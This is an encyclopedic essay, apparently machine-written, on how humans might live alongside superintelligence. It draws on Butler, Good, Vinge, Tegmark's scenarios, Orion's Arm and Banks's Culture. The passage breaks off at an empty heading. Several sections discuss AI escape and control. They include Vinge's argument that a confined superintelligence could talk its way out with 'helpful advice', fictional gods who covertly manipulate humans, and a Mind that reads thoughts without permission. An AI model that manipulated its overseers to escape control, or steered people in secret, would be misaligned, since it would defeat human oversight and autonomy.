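# Humans and other weaker minds living alongside superintelligence after the singularity

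## What coexistence with superintelligence means, and why weaker minds might survive

Superintelligence is an AI or other mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes in *Etzioni 2016 survey* as requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with other people. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans take control of the pace and direction of change, so that humans can no longer predict events.

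Coexistence means that superintelligence exists and weaker minds go on living, whether as citizens, pets or something else. "Weaker minds" covers every thinking or feeling being less intelligent than a superintelligence: unmodified humans (people without mental enhancements, whom some fiction calls "baselines"), enhanced humans, altered animals, lesser AIs and uploads. An upload is a working copy of a particular human mind running on a computer. Nobody has observed coexistence in this sense, because it would come after the singularity. People have to rely on novels, economic and evolutionary models, and arguments from analogy, usually with animals.

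Coexistence should be distinguished from two other outcomes. One is extinction. The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed a rebellion by resentful robots as science fiction and saw the danger in the fact that "human survival requires scarce resources". An AI with other plans for those resources could end humanity without any ill will, so there has to be some reason why humans would survive beside a superintelligence.

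The other is a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes three versions. In "AI-Fizzle" the technology stalls. In "Futurama" it matters as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool. "AI-Dystopia" has the same machines as Futurama, but with mass surveillance and a tiny rich elite. Only the last two of the five worlds contain anything like superintelligence. In "Singularia" the AIs behave like benevolent gods, and in "Paperclipalypse" humans die out. Readers of the post noticed that these two leave out many outcomes between heaven and extinction. The physicist John Preskill asked where the cyborgs were, and another commenter wanted the list to include a future so mixed that whether it was good or bad would be a matter of opinion. Most of the cases that writers have worked out in any detail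 are among these intermediate outcomes.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates. Some specialists have expected superintelligence never to arrive, even without a ban. Of the 80 people who answered a 2016 survey described by AI Impacts, a quarter said "never", and none expected superintelligence within ten years.

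### From Butler to Vinge

The idea that humans might live on under cleverer machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors, because human use selects among machines much as nature selects among animals, and each generation of machines regulates itself a little better than the last. In time humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought humans would probably be better off that way. He reasoned that the machines "will treat us kindly" because they would need humans to fuel, repair and build them, as much as humans need the lower animals.

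Butler's argument assumes that machines will always need humans to build them, and he partly saw that this might not last. He writes that the building of new machines is "always in our hands", but a few lines later he allows that machines may acquire reproductive organs of their own, since nothing would please their makers more. He also observes that machinery already helps to make machinery. If machines come to reproduce without us, they will no longer depend on us and will lose that reason to treat us kindly. His evidence from farming is weak too. He claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, but battery farms may suggest that useful inferiors are treated badly. Butler did not recommend living under machines either. His letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already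 begun. His conjecture about dependence had no formal model until Lo and Zhao built an evolutionary one in 2026.

In 1951, Alan Turing was uncomfortable even with the idea of coexistence in which humans stayed in control. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, and wrote that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

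His wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, described how humans might lose that position. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is especially important because Good also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

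The intelligence explosion may be less violent than its name suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, the physicist Max Tegmark explains that a generation of AI that takes human developers two years might take machine developers two weeks, or two minutes, and that the doubling would naturally stop only at the limits of physics. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, answers that growth may slow or level off if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and Tegmark agrees that it could. Slower growth would give people longer to prepare for coexistence, but a plateau well above human level would leave them in much the same position as a peak set by physics.

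Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human minds within thirty years and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought they might arise from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He also thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine more intelligent than humans would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

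Vinge gave two arguments against the idea that humans could keep a superintelligence under control. The first is that physical confinement would fail. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than its jailers, each of their days gives it the equivalent of some 2,700 years, ample time to compose "helpful advice" that would also lead to its release. The second concerns rules built into the machine's mind. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and that competition between humans would favour the abler, more dangerous kind. The reasoning in the second argument is weaker, since it assumes that nobody can agree to hold back, but it depends less on exotic technology.

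Vinge calls a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weak superhumanity". The strong kind also differs in quality. He suggests that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, might never add up to one human insight. Vinge was a novelist himself, and he observed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He does not explain why, but presumably an author would need a far greater mind to set down the reasoning of one. A novelist can still show what such a mind does and how it looks to weaker ones. Stories about superintelligence, including Vinge's own novels, therefore tend to have weaker minds as their heroes, which makes fiction more useful for understanding coexistence than one might expect.

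The essay also describes the best and worst cases for those who live through the change. At worst, human-level minds survive as components that do signal processing inside larger beings, "more like whales than humans". At best, humans become their own successors, and people who decline to change are treated kindly and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters. Vinge also saw a problem with the best case. A mind whose capacity never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. If it does grow, it may end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it once was.

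### Six reasons for survival

Butler relied on a single reason for machines to spare humans. Later writers offer others, and six of them account for nearly all the cases. All six apply to a superintelligence that is free to act, because when humans keep one confined, it is the confinement that protects them.

The stronger mind may care about the weaker ones. Vinge recalls a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributes to Good, that one should treat one's inferiors as one would like to be treated by one's superiors. A superintelligence that followed this rule would look after humans as it hoped a still greater mind would look after it. Vinge admits that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. Such care also might not last. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, records Tegmark's worry that machines might be excited about helping people at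 first and then grow bored with them, as children do with their Lego.

Sparing weaker minds may also take a superintelligence very little effort. Vinge imagines a servant with a thousand times a person's abilities that grants every safe wish and still has 99.9% of its time free. The remaining 0.1% is roughly equivalent to one full-time human helper. The less effort it takes to spare weaker minds, the less a superintelligence has to care about them for them to survive. Perhaps it would need to care only slightly, but something would still have to make it care.

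The weak may also have something to trade, as a human town might if it owned a river and sold power from its dam to the machines downstream. Barak gave a loosely related reason in the discussion under his post with Aaronson. He argued that no mind, however intelligent, can see far into an uncertain future, so a prudent one would conserve other species in case they turned out to be useful. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could have a thousand separate desires and that happy humans might not be the best way to satisfy any of them. Barak's reply gives a selfish AI a motive to keep some people, but it leaves open how many and in what conditions.

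Law or property may protect weaker minds even where nobody values them. A retired couple, for example, might keep its house and shares because the courts that would have to take them away also protect the machines' claims against one another. The couple's protection then depends on whether the machines still need those courts.

Butler's reason was that machines would depend on humans, as a steam engine depends on a stoker to feed its fire. Dependence resembles trade but is a stronger reason to keep the other party alive, because losing a trade only makes a party poorer, while losing what it depends on stops it from functioning. It is also the reason that will most clearly stop applying. Once machines can do every job, including making machines, they will no longer depend on humans, and humans will have lost most of what they could sell.

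Finally, distance or the laws of physics may keep weaker minds and superintelligence apart. If nothing can travel faster than light, anything sent by a superintelligence would take at least a century to reach a colony a hundred light years away.

### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to lay out the possibilities. Davey reports that Tegmark wrote the scenarios because he thought people picture the future mostly as a list of disasters, which he considered a terrible way to plan a student's career or a society's future. Each scenario has attractions and pitfalls. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in about a sentence.

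Half of the twelve scenarios do not involve coexistence with superintelligence. In "conquerors" the AI gets rid of humanity by a method that humans do not understand, and in "descendants" it replaces them gently enough that they regard it as a worthy child. The other four contain no superintelligence. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, uploads and cyborgs (part human, part machine) live on a guaranteed income after property is abolished. "1984" blocks superintelligence through a surveillance state, and "reversion" blocks it through a return to life in the style of the Amish. In "self-destruction" humanity kills itself before it can build a superintelligence.

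| Outcome | How it works | Who has the final say | What keeps humans alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights. | Each owner, over what is theirs | Property |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this a good thing. | The AI | Care |
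| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. | The AI on that point, humans on others | A narrow goal that leaves them alone |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happier by hidden steps that preserve their feeling of control. | The AI | Care |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth that it produces. | Whoever controls it | Confinement |
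| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. | The AI | Unstated; perhaps curiosity and low cost |

The benevolent dictator and the protector god are both guardians, superintelligences that protect and provide for weaker minds and have the final say. They differ in whether people know this. The gatekeeper is harder to classify. It need not care about anyone, and humans survive it because its builders gave it one small task, but technological progress stops for good and helper robots are held slightly below human intelligence. The enslaved god depends on the confinement that Vinge thought impractical, and even if confinement works, whether the results are good or bad depends on who controls it. None of the six scenarios relies mainly on dependence or distance, two reasons for survival that matter a good deal elsewhere.

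Readers of the book could vote on which future they preferred. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, charted the answers of the first 14,866 people, who had also said whether they wanted superintelligence at all and who should control it. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) put the survey's audience that year at more than 50,000. The respondents were volunteers on the website of an institute that campaigns about AI, so their ranking is no guide to what the public wants. A poll of American adults in autumn 2025 is better evidence, though on a narrower matter. About three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, but the poll does not show which of the six arrangements, if any, they would tolerate.

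### Five questions to ask of any case

Calling a form of coexistence a "utopia" or a "zoo" prejudges too much about it. We can compare cases from novels, economic models and political proposals by asking the same five questions of each.

Coexistence scenarios differ in who holds power and in what keeps the weaker minds alive. Under an enslaved god, a small group of people holds power, so everyone else has more to fear from other humans than from the machine. The weaker minds usually survive for one or more of the six reasons, and a case that rests on only one is fragile.

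People may live well alongside a superintelligence and still be disempowered, meaning that they have lost effective influence over their collective future. Neither their comfort nor their own opinion is good evidence of whether this has happened. Under a superintelligent "protector god", for example, people feel in charge of their lives, and many doubt that it exists.

Whether weaker minds could become superintelligent themselves depends on the kind of coexistence. Vinge, imagining a universe full of benevolent gods, wrote that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. In a libertarian utopia, he could perhaps buy the necessary upgrades. A gatekeeper AI, whose purpose is to prevent a second superintelligence, would have to refuse his wish.

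What would end the arrangement? Butler's would end once engines could reproduce. A guardian's rule might end if its goals changed or a rival arrived. Some arrangements may become so entrenched that no later decision can change them, a condition known as lock-in. Whether lock-in is welcome depends on the answers to the other four questions, and on whether the people who gave those answers could have known they were final.

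## Galaxies with ranks of minds: Vinge's Zones of Thought and Orion's Arm

Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and Orion's Arm, an online setting that volunteers began writing in 2000, each fill a galaxy with many grades of mind, whereas most stories about superintelligence put humans beside a single kind of machine. A being who looks like a god to humans may have another far above it. In Vinge's novel, the lowest grades survive mainly because of the laws of physics, which he altered for this purpose. In Orion's Arm, the gods can go almost anywhere, and ordinary people survive because some gods choose to keep them.

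### The writer's problem

Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing his own fiction. He told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that he liked grand stories of interstellar empires, but that such empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human. More research would not have solved this. In another interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said that Mark Twain could understand the twenty-first century within a day or two of arriving in it, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

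Vinge told Blaschke that an author can use a vast disaster to throw civilization back to a level that readers can follow. Otherwise, he said, the author has to stop superhuman minds from arising, keep them offstage or constrain them in some way.

Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* keeps superintelligent minds offstage by moving its characters through time. They spent the crucial years inside "bobbles", spherical fields in which time stands still. Anyone who emerges after a certain date in the twenty-third century finds an Earth with no people on it. Humanity may have passed through a singularity, or aliens may have destroyed it, but the clues are inconclusive. The characters remain human enough for a reader to follow because they skipped whatever happened.

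The novel therefore has no superintelligence to live beside, but a similar problem arises on a small scale among its survivors. The last people to enter their bobbles, the "high-techs", have machines that obey their thoughts, medicine that makes them practically immortal and private arsenals greater than those of twentieth-century countries. The "low-techs" depend on a high-tech couple, the Korolevs, who spend fifty million years collecting survivors because a new human race needs genetic variety. The Korolevs look after the low-techs because they need them, as Butler expected machines to look after humans, and that need would end once the species was safe. The Korolevs ultimately want a singularity of their own.

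### Four zones

*A Fire Upon the Deep* separates minds by place instead. Its "magical assumption", as Vinge calls it in Lightspeed, is that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. This let him combine stories about the singularity, faster-than-light starships and slower-than-light starships, which would otherwise have had to happen one after another. The galaxy has four zones, arranged roughly as shells.

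The Unthinking Depths are the innermost zone, where even human-level thought fails. In chapter 7 of the novel, the trader Pham Nuwen recalls an expedition of twenty ships that spent a thousand years travelling towards the galactic core. One ship after another fell silent, some after computer failures or gross incompetence. The survivors blamed a faulty component because nobody suspected that the region of space was the cause. Pham thinks his own crew ended up with an IQ of about 60. He remembers tampering with the life support, which probably killed them.

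The Slow Zone comes next and includes Earth. People can think as well there as in any zone farther out except the outermost, but nothing travels faster than light and no computer becomes a true mind. In a working note in the annotated edition, Vinge allows that a machine of human intelligence could run there, but says that building one from scratch would take longer than civilizations there normally last.

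The Beyond lies outside the Slow Zone. Ships and messages there can outrun light, and machines can be conscious. Its inhabitants have better tools than people in the Slow Zone but no greater potential intelligence. The Transcend, the outermost zone, is the only one where anyone can build a truly superhuman mind. Vinge calls such minds Powers.

The critic Clute (2020), in *Introduction*, traces Vinge's Zones to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had hampered electrical and chemical processes and made everyone stupid. In Vinge's galaxy, the strength of this effect depends on location. Brains and computers both rely on such processes, so local physics limits how intelligent a mind can be in each place. As a ship descends into lower zones, its computers are impaired more than its crew's brains. A Power that moved into the Beyond would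 stop being a Power, which protects the people there better than a barrier it might get past.

Very little of this is based on argument. When Vinge asked his test readers whether he had made the link between the zones, intelligence and faster-than-light travel plausible, one answered "Not really, so far". He later told an interviewer that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible" (McCauley, 2009, *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*). Outside fiction, distance might delay a superintelligence, but no known region of space would reduce its intelligence.

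The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place in the Slow Zone. *A Finite Future* (2011) notes that space operas rarely imagine technological progress coming to an end. The characters share a galaxy with superintelligences without knowing it. Complete separation keeps them safe but also prevents them from becoming superintelligent, unless by luck they travel far enough outward.

### Doing business with the Powers

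The people of the Beyond know about the Powers, and some trade with them. *Chapter 7* takes place at Relay, a communications hub whose owners have stayed in business for fifty thousand years. Few Powers stay in contact with lesser beings for more than five or ten years. They lose interest, turn into something else or die, and the lesser beings can't tell which. One Power that is a customer of Relay has been known to the staff for eleven years, so they half-jokingly call it Old One.

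Ravna Bergsndot, a human who works at Relay, theorizes that Powers change so fast that none of them stays the same for long. She reasons that animals without intelligence change only as fast as evolution lets them. Species like ours reach the limits of their zone within a few thousand years of developing technology, but Powers have no such limit. In his notes, Vinge considered another explanation, that Powers seem fickle only because lesser beings see such a small part of them. Ravna's theory is plausible, since a mind that keeps redesigning itself may well lose its old interests, but it does not explain why ten years should be typical.

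Old One is using almost five percent of Relay's capacity and can outbid everybody, but Ravna's manager wants to turn it away. Ravna wonders how anyone tells a Power to leave. The company expects to be there long after Old One has gone and will need its ordinary customers then. Here the weaker party has something to sell, and its main worry is that the stronger one wants too much of it.

Individuals have less protection than the company. Relay's owners are arranging to hand Pham over to Old One. Pham is delighted because he regards the Transcend as heaven, but Ravna fears that Old One will copy his mind and run it in an enormous number of simulations of human nature. Whole civilizations also move to the Transcend and become Powers. Clute observes that they then vanish from the stories of those below. Those who stay behind therefore cannot find out whether the move was worth it.

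### The Blight and the cost of stopping it

The plot begins when human researchers open an ancient archive in the Transcend and wake a hostile superintelligence called the Blight. It takes over whole populations in the Beyond, uses their bodies as puppets and kills several Powers, including Old One. Worse, analysts in the novel notice that the Blight, unlike other Powers, shows no sign of internal change and may never lose interest in ruling the civilizations below it.

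The limit on intelligence in the Beyond and the short attention spans of the Powers had protected the people living there. The Blight does not lose interest, and it gets round the limit by sending ships and captured minds where it cannot go itself. Near the edge of the Slow Zone its fleet is, in Pham's words, "a pitiful thing", but it can still destroy a solar system because its weapons need little intelligence to use.

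Only a change in the zones stops the Blight. In *Chapter 41* Pham, who carries part of the dying Old One in his head, guides a device called the Countermeasure. Someone in the Transcend designed it to work in the lower Beyond, so it has no mind of its own and breaks none of the local limits. It pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, which kills the Blight and also trillions of people whose civilizations relied on the physics of the Beyond.

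Pham also speaks of beings that dislike the Blight and that Old One "only guessed at". If such beings made the zones, the zones are a guardian's policy rather than a law of nature, and weaker minds depend on that guardian after all. In a 1997 mailing list discussion of this question, *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* proposed that the Slow Zone and the Beyond are nurseries for young civilizations. The Low Golden Willow (1997), in the same discussion, quotes the computer scientist Hal Finney, who thought the zones would be overkill for keeping the Powers away from lesser races. The Unthinking Depths support his doubt, because protecting young civilizations doesn't obviously require a region where they cannot think either. The characters never learn whether anyone made the zones, or why.

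In *Re: Zones of Thought*, Yudkowsky (1996) could accept the zones, which require only that the universe contain something we do not know about, but not the Powers. He wrote that a real Power would not fade out after ten years or fall victim to a surprise, and would easily work out what the Countermeasure was and where to find it. He thought Vinge gave the Powers these failings only because the novel required them.

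Yudkowsky is partly right. The Powers are ignorant exactly where the human heroes need them to be, and the book could hardly work otherwise. The SF Encyclopedia points out that the character operated by a transcendent being becomes a believable human actor only after he loses his direct connection to it. But Yudkowsky comes close to equating superintelligence with omniscience. An archive that has lain dormant for billions of years could surprise a very intelligent mind that had never seen it, especially when the enemy inside is also superhuman.

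### The ladder in Orion's Arm

The contributors to Orion's Arm follow stricter rules than Vinge did. They aim for a future that is "plausible at every level" and require a logical explanation for even the most fantastic inventions. Matter can't travel faster than light, though they allow wormholes, which only godlike minds can build. *The Best of Orion's Arm*, an admiring outside guide, describes the project as a wiki without a franchise, because encyclopedia entries vastly outnumber stories. Since stories make up so little of the project, it has less need for heroes who win.

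Orion's Arm extends some ten thousand years into the future and counts its years from the 1969 Moon landing. Its inhabitants rank minds by how many singularities separate them from ordinary people. Anyone past the first singularity is a "transapient", and minds at the fourth level or higher are "archailects", popularly known as AI gods. Orion's Arm's *The Rise of the Archailects* gives dates for these steps, which the table lists in our calendar.

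| Level | Kind of mind | First widely reached |
|---|---|---|
| S:0 | Ordinary minds: humans, uploads, altered animals, robots and lesser AIs | Before the first singularity |
| S:1 | Basic transapients, who run much of civilization | About 2270 to 2500 |
| S:2 | High transapients | 3587 |
| S:3 | "Godlings" | 4149 |
| S:4 | The first archailects | 4551 |
| S:5 | Major archailects, whose parts wormholes join across interstellar space | About 5900 |
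| S:6 | The highest archailects | About 8000 to 10,000 |

The canon page of Orion's Arm, which lists what contributors must treat as true, adopts Vinge's premise that ordinary minds can barely understand what lies past a singularity. It applies the premise at every level, so that even superintelligent minds can barely understand those at the levels above them. Superintelligence gives no lasting security in this setting. When the second level appeared, the first-level AIs then in charge were as baffled by it as unmodified humans had been by the first AIs.

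Vinge's argument supports the first step well enough, but the later ones are harder to justify. A goldfish has no language or science, while a first-level transapient has both and can presumably follow any explanation broken into small enough pieces. There may be several more thresholds like the one between goldfish and people, or there may be none, and the contributors chose the number six by their sense of design.

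Any kind of being can ascend, though often only with great effort or help from a higher mind. Scholars in the setting accept the "Borodin Conjecture", which holds that every mental architecture has an upper limit, so a mind must change its basic design to pass it, not just run on a larger computer. In Orion's Arm, an institute eventually built an AI with a higher limit than its predecessors. It was single-minded and useless, but it showed that the earlier limit could be passed, and capable second-level AIs followed within 25 years.

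An unmodified human in this setting can ascend to become a god, but would also lose much of their former self. By the third level, the old mind is "little more than an armature" for the new one. The new mind keeps all of the old one's information but reworks its memories until they are barely recognizable. Vinge had raised the same worry in his 1993 essay.

### Life at the bottom

*Sophonts*, the Orion's Arm catalogue of the setting's peoples, describes unmodified humans as a population that has been shrinking for several thousand years and that many observers now consider an endangered species. They live mostly in isolated habitats, reserves and parks, where they breed readily. Their neighbours associate them with human supremacists and opponents of technology. Enhancement probably explains much of the decline, since most people of human descent have at least a better memory, stronger immunity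 or a longer life than we do.

Other ordinary minds include uploads, who may copy themselves many times where local law permits it or their work demands it. "Provolves", animals given human-level intelligence, have always governed themselves. "Splices", animals with added human traits, were often pets and servants, and some still are. Robots were mistreated in several periods but have since won universal rights in the "Civilized Galaxy", the region where the law respects thinking beings. Some spaceships are people too, and most of them love their work so much that separation from it distresses them. This suggests that designers can make a weaker mind feel that servitude is its calling.

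All ordinary minds in theory have full rights wherever Earth's descendants have settled, but outside the Civilized Galaxy a transapient may own them. Within it, the average citizen lives about 1,500 years, can keep a backup copy and enjoys more freedom and wealth than anyone alive today. According to Orion's Arm, citizens cannot change their society unless the local gods want or allow it. Otherwise they can only leave for another god's territory or for "the Wilds", where nobody guarantees their safety.

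The gods also shape what people want. Citizens are "sometimes, often, usually, or always" under subtle manipulation that makes them useful to transapients, or at least harmless. The manipulation may even increase their sense of freedom. Unlike the people under Tegmark's "protector god", they know that their gods exist, but by definition they cannot tell how often they are being manipulated. They are very comfortable but disempowered. Legal rights protect citizens from one another but offer little protection against gods who can keep them from ever wanting to use those rights.

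Some gods care about things other than humanity. The first great one, GAIA, grew out of a nanotechnological shield built to protect the Earth. In 2591 she saved the planet's living environment and expelled several billion people. Many of their descendants spent generations in crowded space habitats.

### Why the gods always win

Orion's Arm's *Intertoposophic Conflict* tells contributors not to write the common plot in which plucky humans outwit the machine. Its policy is that beings of a lower level do not deliberately fight a higher one and win. It argues that no one can out-think a mind at least one level up on its own terms, or understand technology from more than one level up. A mind two levels higher can easily model its opponent's thoughts, so it will seldom be surprised. The guide also warns authors that the higher mind will have thought of any weakness a human writer can think of,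 and will not leave the cell keys within reach unless it wants the prisoner to escape.

The rule has rare exceptions. A higher being might lose if it made a series of mistakes, misunderstood its surroundings or faced an alliance of countless enemies, but even then its defeat would be very unlikely. The victors could almost never be sure they had won. They might have beaten a decoy, or a rival god might have used them, in which case they were no more victorious "than a scalpel is victorious over a tumour". *A Fire Upon the Deep* arguably obeys this rule, since humans carry the Countermeasure to the right place, but a Transcendent machine and the remains of a Power defeat the enemy.

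This rule is based more on argument, and less on the needs of a story, than any other feature of the setting. Its weakness is that a more intelligent being can be defeated without being out-thought, as when microbes kill people. The editors reply that the right comparison is with humans who have had tens of thousands of years to accumulate knowledge and improve themselves, and who can safely ignore smallpox. They concede that the first beings to reach a higher level may have been vulnerable. If so, weaker minds have real influence only at the beginning, before the stronger ones have built a civilization.

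The editors are less convincing on how the victors behave. They note that some people protect animals from cruelty and that people also kill animals that harm them, and they see no reason to expect less compassion or more forgiveness from transapients. But human compassion developed in families and tribes, and an AI need not share that history. The comparison shows that a stronger mind can be kind to weaker ones, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen.

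### Why the gods keep people

The Orion's Arm article *Archailects* offers several guesses about why many gods tend large populations of lesser beings. They may do it for creative or artistic purposes, out of fondness for people, or on a whim. They may want a supply of future gods, or see the work as a kind of farming or gardening. They may also have some motive that ordinary minds could not understand.

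The canon page of Orion's Arm goes further and says that the gods need the lesser minds, in an ecology like a food pyramid where every higher mind requires a larger number of lower ones. This is Butler's dependence again, on a galactic scale. A real food pyramid narrows towards the top because animals use up most of the energy they eat, so little passes to the next level. The contributors give no similar mechanism for the gods' dependence and say only that ordinary minds cannot understand it. It looks as if the dependence came from the need for characters, since most of the setting's inhabitants might otherwise have no reason to be there.

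The rest of the setting also fits the pyramid badly. Some transapients split off from archailects without ever having been lesser minds, so the gods can make at least some other transapients themselves. In several empires, gods have reached the fifth level with few human subjects, because the AIs there long ago abandoned humans as irrelevant. Any lesser minds that gods need can therefore be AIs. One such empire may already have far more computing power than the human-friendly ones.

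The same physics permits a god who tends weaker minds, one who evicts them and one who does not notice them. *The Best of Orion's Arm* praises hard science fiction by arguing that two equally rigorous authors who start from the same physics will reach nearly the same conclusions, which may be true of starships but is not true of the gods' intentions.

The contributors are right not to explain how the gods think, since no human author could. The omission is believable because they describe everything as ordinary inhabitants know it, including rumours and errors. But they do not always keep to this viewpoint. One article states that archailects never delude themselves, which no ordinary mind could check.

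People can still see what the gods do. The human-friendly empires have stayed fairly stable for about six thousand years, and a pattern that lasts so long needs a cause even if nobody can follow the thoughts behind it. The proposed motives also lead to different futures. Gods who are fond of humans can lose that fondness, gods who tend humans like a garden may weed some of them out, and gods who want recruits will lose interest in people who refuse to ascend. An inhabitant would need to know which motive was at work to judge whether her grandchildren were safe, and the setting has a gap here.

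The history of Orion's Arm suggests a better explanation for human survival than the food pyramid. The setting has at least ten thousand archailects, with very different aims. Some drove humans out or forgot about them, while others kept them, and most stories about human life naturally take place under those that kept them. Humans could survive in such a galaxy even if most archailects cared nothing for them, as long as a few friendly ones were strong enough to hold their territory.

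## Iain M. Banks's Culture: machines that choose to keep human company

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) made the motives of his superintelligences much plainer than those of the gods in Orion's Arm, where people can only guess why they are kept. His superintelligences, called Minds, run the Culture, a civilization he introduced in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and wrote about for the rest of his life. The Minds look after trillions of people mainly because they like them. Banks called the Culture his "secular heaven" in a CNN interview, which the critic Alan Jacobs quotes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009). Most of Banks's critics accept that life there would be pleasant but doubt whether it would have much meaning.

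### Manners instead of laws

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society of some thirty trillion people, spread thinly through the galaxy. They come from seven or eight humanlike species and are not descended from us. The Culture found Earth in 1977 and left it alone as part of a control group, to learn whether interfering with other worlds does any good.

The Culture began about nine thousand years earlier, when ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that controlled them. Banks thought space favours such rebels because a self-sufficient ship can leave, whereas an army can besiege an enclave on a planet. A government that destroys the ship also loses whatever the ship produced. The people aboard need one another to stay alive, so he expected "socialism within, anarchy without".

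Most citizens live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across that can each hold some fifty billion people. A Mind at the hub usually runs the factories, transport and communications. Other Minds run starships, and each ship serves as its Mind's body. Drones are floating robots of roughly human intelligence, with the same rights as humans. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so the Culture exploits nobody. Energy and materials are practically unlimited, and there is no money.

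The humans are enhanced. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain and can release mood-altering drugs from glands in their heads. They are more intelligent than we are, but not immensely.

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. Murderers are offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", which follows them for life to prevent another killing. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) considers the slap-drone a plausible extension of the electronic ankle tag. He points out that it removes the need for criminal courts, one of the main functions of a state.

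A society can manage without police more easily if machines watch nearly everyone. Citizens carry a terminal, a small device that connects them to the local Mind. In *The Player of Games* (1988), people have fallen off cliffs and survived because their terminals relayed the scream and a drone arrived in time to catch them. In *Iain M. Banks*, Leach (2018) compares the relationship between Minds and citizens to that of parent and child. She notes that the Culture's scary stories start with somebody losing a terminal, as ours start with somebody straying from the path in the woods.

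Manners also restrain the Minds. The contents of a person's head are practically the only private property in the Culture, and reading them without permission is extremely rude. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the Grey Area does it anyway. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes how the other Minds shun the ship and call it "Meatfucker". They do not stop it, so humans keep their privacy only because most Minds care what other Minds think of them.

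### Why the Minds keep humans

A Culture starship needs no crew. Banks gives the humans and drones aboard a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He repeated the phrase in an interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), and added that humans in a way give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do".

The second half of that remark is hard to believe, because Minds hardly need passengers to pass the time. According to Fetlińska, they spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws and living in them, which they call Infinite Fun. A ship in *Excession*, whose duties included talking to and empathizing with the people aboard, gives a better reason for keeping human company. It says that anyone in that position soon becomes fascinated by people. Minds even gossip with one another about how their former passengers' careers and love affairs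 turned out. Fetlińska argues that Minds and humans get on because they share emotions, language and a love of stories.

This shared character is partly designed, since AIs build new AIs to want to live, to experience things and to understand them. Banks thought such a mind would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, because nothing would be left to find out.

Keeping people also takes few of the Culture's resources. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface, and that the loose debris in a typical solar system would be enough for at least one. Of the six reasons for survival, two therefore apply in the Culture: the Minds care about people, and people need only a small share of the resources. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the Culture, proposed trade as another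 reason, since a country that is worse at producing everything can still have something worth selling. Another reader replied that the matter in humans would produce far more if it were used to build more Minds. That reply is sound where matter is scarce, but the Culture has so much that its Minds don't need to trade with humans or use their matter.

### What humans still decide

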